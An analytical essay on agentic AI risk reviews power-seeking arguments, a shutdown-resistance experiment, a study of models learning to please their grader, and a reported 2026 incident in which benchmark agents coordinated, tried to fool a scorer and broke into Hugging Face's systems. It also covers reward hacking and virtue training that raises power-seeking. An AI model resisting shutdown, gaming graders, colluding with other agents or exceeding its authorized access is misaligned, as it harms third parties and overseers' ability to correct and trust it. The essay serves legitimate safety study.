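But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can rule one out, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome would rule it out, while an agent that wants only one would raise its chance. Without knowing the agent's goals, we cannot say which choice gives it more useful power.

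Tarsney concludes that the result is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that can do almost anything. It is much less useful for predicting the behavior of agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power takes resources and is risky. Gaining power also does not always mean taking it from others. If everyone in a group ordering pizza will accept any topping that anyone suggests, each member can decide the toppings, so all of them have complete power at once. They compete for power when they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

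### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad argues that power might be useful for an agent's goals without the agent pursuing it, and that an agent might pursue some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too.

Carlsmith has a partial answer. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People often leave power alone because it is hard to get or because others would stop them, and these restraints might not hold back a far more capable AI. In Thorstad's bank robbery example, the restraint comes instead from the person's own values. In the shutdown example, greater ability would make the switch easier to disable, but it would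 not remove any reluctance that came from the system's respect for people's decisions.

The dispute depends largely on whether developers can give AI such values. Thorstad is fairly optimistic and thinks that language models already understand morality too well to make the crude mistakes in older examples. Asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was curing cancer quickly, GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. Carlsmith had anticipated this kind of evidence, arguing that a capable system will probably understand what people want, but that the difficulty is getting it to pursue that for its own sake. GPT-4o's answer shows that it recognised the right response in a conversation, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

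Thorstad also points out that no known case of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to a wish to disempower humanity, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. This is a good reason to doubt that imperfect training normally leads to catastrophe, but it is less reassuring about rare failures in systems that people copy widely or trust with a lot of power. Tarsney, who is unsure how hard alignment will be, observes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

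### A different mechanism and different safeguards

If the five premises are true of a system, it harms people by a different mechanism from a faulty tool. Having a goal is not enough to create this difference. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and should supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This misaligned behaviour could be very harmful, but engineers can take over and correct it, much as they would repair a fault. The mechanism changes if the AI hacks into other computers to improve its plans or prevents the engineers from taking over. Carlsmith argues that without this kind of power-seeking, the harm a system can do is limited more by the power it already has.

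Burglars and hackers also study safeguards and look for ways around them, so someone who misuses a tool AI can be as much of an adversary as an agentic AGI. But an adversary inside the system that people are testing would be new, and it might be more capable than the testers. Herd's contrast between agentic AGI and accidents is therefore stronger than the contrast between agentic AGI and misuse.

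Some safeguards against human adversaries would also work against an AI with goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a contractor who mainly wants money. The employer pays for the work, keeps the contractor out of the company's bank account and relies on the law to discourage theft. Developers could similarly limit what an AI can do and make cooperation worth more to it than resistance. In the shutdown example, surprise inspections would deter the system from disabling the switch if they caught more than 10% of attempts and the system was then shut down. But these measures have to keep up with the system's abilities, since a contractor who was much better at hacking might get into the account anyway.

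Engineers would also have to judge permission limits differently for agents than for faulty tools. Suppose a restriction mistakenly allows one command in 10,000. A faulty program that issued 100 commands at random would have about a 1% chance of hitting that command. An agent looking for a way past the restriction might test the commands one by one, or read the code and find the mistake without testing any.

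## Do today's AI agents pursue goals nobody gave them?

AI agents sometimes act against their users' clear wishes. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases so far. In 25 of them, the agent knowingly went beyond its task and took steps to avoid detection. The catalogue does not show how common such behaviour is, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

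It is also hard to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. If an agent keeps working after a warning that its computer is about to shut down, there are at least four possible explanations, and each suggests a different way to stop the behavior.

| Explanation | Why does the agent keep working? | What should stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | It takes finishing the task to be the more important instruction | A clearer instruction |
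| Imitation of human text | It acts as people or fictional machines do in the text it learned from | A prompt that suggests a different role |
| A habit of seeking reward | Finished tasks earned reward in training | A belief that stopping earns more |
| A stable goal of its own | Shutdown would prevent something it pursues in many situations | None of these, reliably |

The explanations can overlap. For example, a habit of seeking reward could become so general that it amounts to a stable goal.

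### Working through a shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran an experiment much like this, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes and criticises. They asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each new one. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that some leading models may resist shutdown in some circumstances, and that developers may struggle to remove the behaviour.

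*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the experiment gives this conclusion some support. But it notes that continuing to solve maths problems does no significant harm, and that most of the other models' results could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also doubts that the findings are strong evidence of what models do when both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear.

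The models may therefore well have misread their instructions, since a request to solve the whole list conflicts with a shutdown partway through and a model has to prioritize one. But ambiguity alone does not explain why three models resisted so often when most others did not. Those three seem to have had a stronger tendency to finish what they had started, which they may have learned in training, where finished tasks earn reward.

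The result also fits instrumental convergence, since a model that shuts down cannot finish the list. Researchers could test whether staying on is a goal in itself for a model by announcing the shutdown after it has solved the last problem. A model whose only goal was to finish the list would then have no reason to resist.

### How steadily do models pursue a goal?

If models had strong goals, we would expect them at least to use the abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models do this for goals that people give them. Their score compares a model's result with the result of choosing at random and with the best result its own abilities would allow:

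```
score = (actual − random) / (best its abilities allow − random)
```

In one task, a model has to pick two blocks from a set of three to five and stack them into the tallest tower it can. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is slightly wrong, so it needs several to be sure which blocks are tallest. In a separate test, the researchers ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, which shows how well it can measure. Suppose towers would average 15 cm if the model chose blocks at random and 17 cm if it measured as well as it could. If its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

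This score separates lack of effort from lack of skill, unlike the measures of agency that look only at success. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Current models are far more capable, so these scores may no longer apply, but they show that a language model does not automatically use its full abilities to pursue a goal.

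An agent can also do the wrong thing without pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in a consistent way, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or at random. They usually ran each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

```
error = bias² + variance
incoherence = variance / error
```

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Suppose two agents write code that has to pass two tests. One always passes the first test and fails the second, while the other fails one of the two at random. Both fail half the tests, but the first agent has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5.

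Hägele and colleagues gave science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every run to a question about being disconnected, which we would not expect from a model with a settled goal of staying on.

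Hägele and colleagues predict that failures of future AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their method measures whether an agent's results are consistent, not whether its aims are. An agent determined to pass a test by any means might cheat differently each time and appear incoherent, while one that always misread the same instruction would appear coherent without having a hidden goal. They also found that combining several attempts made errors more consistent, so a group of agents that check one another's work might behave more consistently than any one of them.

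### Learning to please the grader

Reward hacking, like that of the robot that covers its camera, does not require a system to know that it is receiving a reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn reward and acts on that reasoning. A well-known AI that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by deciding not to cheat on a coding task because a grader would probably notice. Such a model behaves well only as long as it expects the grader to notice cheating.

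Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

1. They made two copies of a model.
2. They trained the first copy on invented documents which said that its grader rewarded finishing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The second copy's documents said the opposite.
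3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

They could have stated these preferences in the prompt, but the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training.

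| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually chose whichever of the two the grader was supposed to prefer. It was already breaking the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents. So the documents did not teach it to be dishonest, but believing that its grader rewarded honesty was enough to make it keep the promise.

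The late version might simply have been more easily influenced by documents. To check, Højmark and colleagues invented preferences about trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader rather than users or developers. When the documents set two other parties against each other, its choices changed comparatively little. They also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

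This is the best evidence for the reward-seeking explanation, because the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader and its behaviour changed accordingly. Neither misread instructions nor imitation of human text would explain why the effect grew during reinforcement learning. But the experiment does not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. The o3 versions were also unfinished, and safety training might have changed the result.

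Not all training of this kind produces the effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a small project on a single model, but it suggests that the result depends on how developers train a model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for studying such differences. It uses quantities that researchers can measure and compare to describe the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler model, similarly suggests that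 enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare.

Training a model in more varied environments could favour thinking about the grader over tricks that each work in only one environment. Suppose each round of practice in an environment raises the odds of a trick that works only there by 1%. Thinking about the grader helps in every environment, but less, so each round raises its odds by only 0.2%. After 1,000 rounds in one environment, the odds of the trick have risen about 21,000-fold and the odds of thinking about the grader about sevenfold. If developers instead spread the 1,000 rounds evenly over 20 environments, each with its own trick, the model practises each trick only 50 times. The odds of each trick then rise only about 1.6-fold, while the odds of thinking about the grader still rise about sevenfold.

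This can happen even if the model has no goal at the start. But developers want AI agents that can handle many kinds of task, which gives them a reason to use varied training.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in August as Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

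OpenAI was using a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be breached through the specified weakness, which means many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board in under a week. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators call "highly-persistent", and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

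The agents soon worked out the hidden codes without using the specified weakness. They did not simply submit them, because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. But OpenAI was not using a scorer that read these records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the codes.

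The investigators used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60% appeared to be mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, while about 30% appeared to be mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully and warn that the AI they used was often unreliable.

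Misread instructions explain little of this behavior. One agent's reasoning included the line "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and the investigators found no case in which an agent decided that the attack was an intended part of its task. But agents received requests from other agents on the message board and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate during parts of their training.

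Reward-seeking fits the agents' behavior much better, because they acted on their beliefs about the scorer even when those beliefs were false. Yet some agents did things that would not have improved their own scores. They shared discoveries freely and ran risky experiments to help others, knowing they might fail their own task as a result. Many of these agents already thought they had little chance of passing, so they may have had little to lose. One that still had a large budget hesitated to give up its own chance, then agreed after other agents urged it to.

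Imitation may explain some of this cooperation. The agents greeted the message board excitedly, called themselves a "collective" and spoke of sacrifice, much as people might in a story. They also tended to do what the others were doing. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in, and one justified continuing partly by saying that its peers were doing it. Imitation less easily explains why so many of them concentrated on the scorer.

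The evidence for a stable goal beyond the test is weak. The agent that coordinated much of the earlier work on the scorer hoped that Hugging Face might be connected to the target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when others found no connection. Agents often reasoned about how to avoid automated security checks, but rarely about how to avoid detection by people. Some accepted the end of their own run, rather than trying to survive, in return for information that would help the others.

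The agents' ethical reasoning had a small effect. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But agents considered alerting people in only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and none alerted anyone. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

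The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, but the rest did not necessarily refuse, since many may never have found the message board.

### Does the behaviour come from agency or from training?

If agency itself caused this behaviour, we would expect most capable agents to behave similarly, but in the shutdown experiment they did not. Three models resisted in about nine runs out of ten. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* observes that most of the results for the other models could count against widespread resistance.

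Agency makes some unintended behaviour possible. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, warns that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests, and a model that can only produce text has fewer ways to cheat. But all the models in the shutdown experiment could run commands, so agency alone cannot explain why only some of them usually resisted. Ability may partly explain the difference, since the three models that resisted most were also the most capable. Training may also contribute. One of the three was o3, whose unfinished versions increasingly sided with the grader during training, whereas Olmo 3 showed no such effect. The shutdown experiment cannot separate the effects of ability and training, because the models differed in both.

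Experiments that change how models are trained give more direct evidence. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with loopholes in their rules. Models trained on these games often learned to exploit the loopholes for reward without being told to.

Punishing the cheating that developers detect may teach a model to cheat in ways they miss. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an alternative in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. When a monitor detected cheating, the researchers confined the adjustments that followed to a separate set of parameters, which they removed after training. In small models, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. So at least in these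 models, developers could remove a habit of cheating without making the model less of an agent.

Training can also encourage good behaviour. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved a model's behaviour on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

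Some unintended aims may come from the character that developers ask a model to adopt. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained copies of the same models on different sets of principles, including one that described a virtuous agent and one that described an agent subordinate to people. With more safety training, the "virtuous" models increasingly endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI. The tests covered behaviour such as seeking power and wanting freedom from constant monitoring. The "subordinate" models showed the least of this dangerous behaviour but were the most willing to help users do harm.

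Del Pinal and colleagues suggest that models have already learned a concept of a wise and virtuous person from their training text. A developer who asks for good character might therefore also get a human reluctance to accept control, which supports the imitation explanation. But the principles in this experiment called for autonomy and a sense of self-worth, so the developers had partly asked for the result.

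### How far is this from agentic AGI?

The unintended aims in these cases mostly came from tasks that someone had set. To finish a list of problems or pass a test, the agents used means that the user had not allowed. The Hugging Face agents already did more than a faulty tool does, because they changed their methods when a safeguard blocked them. Agentic AGI as Herd describes it would also pursue goals that extend far beyond any one task.

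Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly consistent with a family of motives centred on performing well in training and tests. Such a motive could persist from one task to the next, even if each task is short. A capable enough model with this motive might try to take control of the process that rewards it, as Cohen and colleagues argued.

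The limited length of each run may also offer less protection than it seems to. At Hugging Face, agents whose time was running out passed their notes to others. A later group that found the message board adopted the first group's method for proving who wrote a message. A project can therefore continue after every agent that started it has stopped, even if none of them had a long-range goal.

Researchers could look for longer-range goals by telling an agent that it has already passed its task, then leaving it with spare time and tools. An agent whose only goal was the task should stop, while one with a further goal might carry on. But stopping would not prove that an agent had no further goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong goals may still behave well because doing so is useful to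 it, so the paper combines tests of behaviour with an examination of the model's internals.

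## Will agentic AI be built because it is useful?

Herd's case for expecting agentic AGI relied on *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen's reply to Karnofsky's proposal for AI that only gives advice. Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools because they get more done by not waiting for people, and become more intelligent by choosing what to compute, read and try. The pressure to make AI agentic comes from the people who build and use it.

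### The person becomes the slowest step

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, including 6 minutes in which a person reviews the result. If AI does the other 54 minutes of work ten times faster, that part takes 5.4 minutes and the whole job takes 11.4. Review was a tenth of the job and is now more than half of it. In general:

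```
speed-up of the whole job = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)
```

Here h is the share of the original time that the person takes, and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. When h is 0.1, the job can never run more than ten times faster, however large s is.

| Speed of the AI's part | Time with review | Time without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 60 minutes | 54 minutes | 1.1 times faster |
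| 10 times faster | 11.4 minutes | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 6.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 12 times faster |

The better an AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person from its decisions. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, a faster program can at most double the trading speed, which would be a severe disadvantage against rivals that trade without a person. A firm might even accept an AI that was worse in other respects to avoid that delay.

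Human help may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", a human plays with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click, and that people now mainly help by preparing openings.

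But Amdahl's law describes how long a single job takes, and a firm with many jobs has other options. It can hire more reviewers, have the AI start the next job while somebody checks the last one, or check only a sample. If people review one job in ten, the average job in the example takes 6 minutes, almost as fast as with no review. The argument is therefore strongest where each decision is urgent, as in trading. Elsewhere it implies that people will check less of what AI does, but not that they will stop checking.

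### What mistakes cost

Having a person review an AI's work takes time but prevents harm. Suppose each review costs $10 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $1,000. If the AI makes an error in 2% of jobs, a review prevents $16 of damage on average, so it is worth keeping. If the error rate falls to 1%, the review prevents only $8 of damage, and the firm saves money by dropping it. But if an error costs $100,000, the review is worth keeping until the AI makes fewer than one error in 8,000 jobs. We should expect people to stop reviewing the AI's work early where mistakes are cheap and reversible, and late, if ever, where one mistake is ruinous.

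Liability matters because a firm counts only the costs it has to pay. If other people bear nine-tenths of the $1,000 loss, a review that prevents $16 of damage is worth only $1.60 to the firm, so the firm will drop it. Making the firm pay for the whole loss would give it a reason to keep the reviewer. How useful an agent is to its owner therefore depends partly on rules society can change.

*How are AI agents used?* cites cases in which agents mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. It points out that the agents could do such damage because they had tools for irreversible actions.

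### Does making choices make a system more intelligent?

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence more important than the one about speed. A simple case illustrates it. Suppose a system has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". If it learns from examples at random points, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the change to within a thousandth, and about a million to locate it to within a millionth. If it can choose its examples, which researchers call active learning, it can ask about the middle of the scale, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Ten questions are enough to get within a thousandth, because halving the scale ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it, and 20 are enough to get within a millionth.

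Gwern finds similar gains throughout AI development:

- While answering a question, a model can concentrate on the most relevant parts of the input and spend longer on the hard ones.
- During training, a program can select the examples from which a model will learn most.
- When developers design a new model, another program can search for better settings or a better structure.
- In the outside world, a system can run an experiment, look at the result and choose the next experiment.

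AlphaGo shows how large the gain can be. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Then it played against itself, tried positions that weren't in those records, and became superhuman.

Herd also points out that subgoals can shrink the search for a plan. Suppose a plan needs ten steps and there are ten options at each, which makes 10 billion possible plans. If the system can identify a halfway point that a good plan must pass through, it can search for each half separately, with 100,000 possibilities for each half, or 200,000 in total.

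However, most of these gains don't require an agent in Karnofsky's sense. He distinguished agents from tools by who carries out the plan, whereas Gwern counts almost any useful choice as a little agency, including a model's choice of which words to concentrate on. A route planner can set a subgoal, such as reaching a certain bridge, and still leave the driving to the user. A chatbot can spend longer on a hard question and still only answer it. Gwern's evidence mainly supports building tools that make many choices internally. Only experiments in the outside world give developers a reason to let the system act there, and even then a person could approve each one, though the system would learn more slowly.

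Making those choices internally could be harmful, because a planner that is good at finding useful subgoals may identify preventing interference as one. This is Herd's own example of a dangerous subgoal.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools:

1. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it equivalent to a tool.
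2. Where other actions would not help, the agent can refrain from them and do as well as the tool.
3. Where other actions would help, the agent can take them and do better.
4. An agent can therefore always match or exceed a tool.

Gwern's claim assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that it looks far enough ahead for the benefits of trying things out to outweigh the losses.

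The proof is sound for an ideal agent, but real agents may not meet the first condition. Suppose a firm gives an agent 100 tasks, and acting helps with only ten of them, earning an extra $5 each, or $50 in total. If the agent also acts needlessly in 3% of the other 90 tasks, and each needless action does $20 of damage, the firm loses $54. It would have done $4 better with a tool, even though the agent could in principle have behaved like one.

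The proof also does not establish whose goals the agent serves. Extra options help a system achieve its own objective, which can leave the user worse off if the user's objective is different. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had more ways to raise their scores than a model that could only write text, but this did not benefit OpenAI.

An agent's ability to act can also be a disadvantage, because other people respond to what a system is able to do. A hospital might let a program read its patients' records if the program had no way of sending them anywhere, but refuse the same access to an agent that had only been told not to send them. The tool would then have better information than the agent. Whether agents outperform tools in practice depends on how often such cases arise and how well agents learn when not to act.

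### Barak's reply

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them and that a human need not always be in the loop. But he disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. Barak argues that it is hard to find a better way of turning computing power into intelligence than training a model to predict a fixed body of data. His example was GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, in which a light "adapter" turned a text predictor into a useful chatbot. He called the predictor an "intelligence forklift" and said it had taken 99.9% of the computing power. Barak expects specialisation, with agents doing some jobs while large passive models do most of the intellectual work.

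This is a serious objection to the idea that a system must act to become intelligent. GPT-3.5 gained most of its ability without choosing what to read or try. But the 99.9% figure describes an old model, and training has changed since. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Today's models, somewhat like AlphaGo, learn first by prediction and then by practice.

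If Barak is right, Gwern's economic argument becomes stronger. A developer who has already paid for the predictor can turn it into an agent at little extra cost, so even a small advantage would justify the expense. But a developer who stopped at the predictor would give up little intelligence, which would make it easier for a cautious company or country to do without agents.

### From useful to inevitable

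Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insists that the pressure to adopt them will always be there. Herd goes further and finds it implausible that humanity would collectively stop short of fully agentic AI.

Katja Grace, writing about slowing AI progress, has pointed out that societies have held back other technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, despite their likely value. So usefulness alone does not make a technology inevitable. But cloning a person requires specialised skills, offends many people's moral beliefs and offers little immediate profit, whereas an agent needs only a capable model and some ordinary code, and it benefits its owner immediately.

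Nuclear power is a closer parallel because it is commercially valuable. Some countries have restricted or abandoned it, while others have continued to build reactors. If agents followed that pattern, restrictions would reduce their number without preventing them. That could be enough to limit harm from everyday agents, but perhaps not from agentic AGI, since a single such system might be dangerous. Few organisations can build the most capable models, though, so a few holdouts would matter less than they would for a technology anyone could develop.

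### The prediction since 2012

Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default still looked right in 2023, when language models showed little agency. Respondents to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* disagreed about what this meant. One gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing generative AI but thought Gwern was ultimately winning, because developers were turning the models into agents as fast as they could. Elsewhere, a reader of the same question thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become much more general than Karnofsky's side would have predicted while remaining "extremely non-agentic". This reader had expected general ability to require agency.

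Another respondent compared the models with a 2017 story about how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron. The respondent thought that a robot running a language model would soon do this with ordinary common sense, without flooding the room or hurting anyone, and would stop if asked. On this view, agents would arrive as predicted but be easier to instruct than the theorists had feared.

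*How are AI agents used?* covers tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting a model to outside software. It sorts them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over those 16 months.

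| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Developers have published more tools for reading than for acting, but users mostly download the ones that act. Tools with a wide reach, such as those that control a web browser or a whole computer, make up 14% of those published but 45% of downloads. This fits Gwern's claim that people want things done rather than advice on how to do them.

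A download shows that somebody installed a tool, not that an agent used it, and the study could match only about a fifth of the tool collections to download data. Computer and mathematical occupations also account for 92% of the downloads, though they employ only 1.8% of the world's workers. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, agents' use of tools had risen to only about 15% of the text processed by late 2025. Agents had become a major product in software development well before they were common elsewhere.

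Agents are also helping to build more tools for agents. The share of new tool collections that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share may be higher, because these figures count only assistance that left a clear label.

### How much work can agents do?

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

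1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%.

An agent with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person five hours. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works alone, since it is usually several times faster than the person when it succeeds.

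The longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. In January 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisited the forecast in March. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low.

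These time horizons have become hard to measure precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with more uncertainty about the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

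The difficulty of increasing task length by a given multiple also depends on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that people paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The average project represents about 25 hours of professional work. An agent must complete each project from start to finish, and it succeeds only if the result meets the standard a client would expect from a human professional.

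| Date | Best agent's success rate | Equivalent number of projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the 2.5% figure when they introduced the index. The July figure, for Claude Fable 5, comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which tested newer models with better scaffolding. Anthropic reported the latest figure, for Claude Fable 5.2, when it released the model. In 13 months, agents went from failing nearly all of this work to completing about two-fifths of it. This improvement also weakens the objection that agents are too unreliable to be worth using, at least where a client can check the result before paying.

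Agents still do worse on work that is harder to specify or check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks, including designing a new test of AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

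Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. Naam compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark results. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But the expected horizons were converted from scores on a different index, not measured by METR, and critics told Naam that this index might not be suitable and that some of the internal tasks might have been impossible. The exact ratios are doubtful, but OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

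### Which part of the prediction came true?

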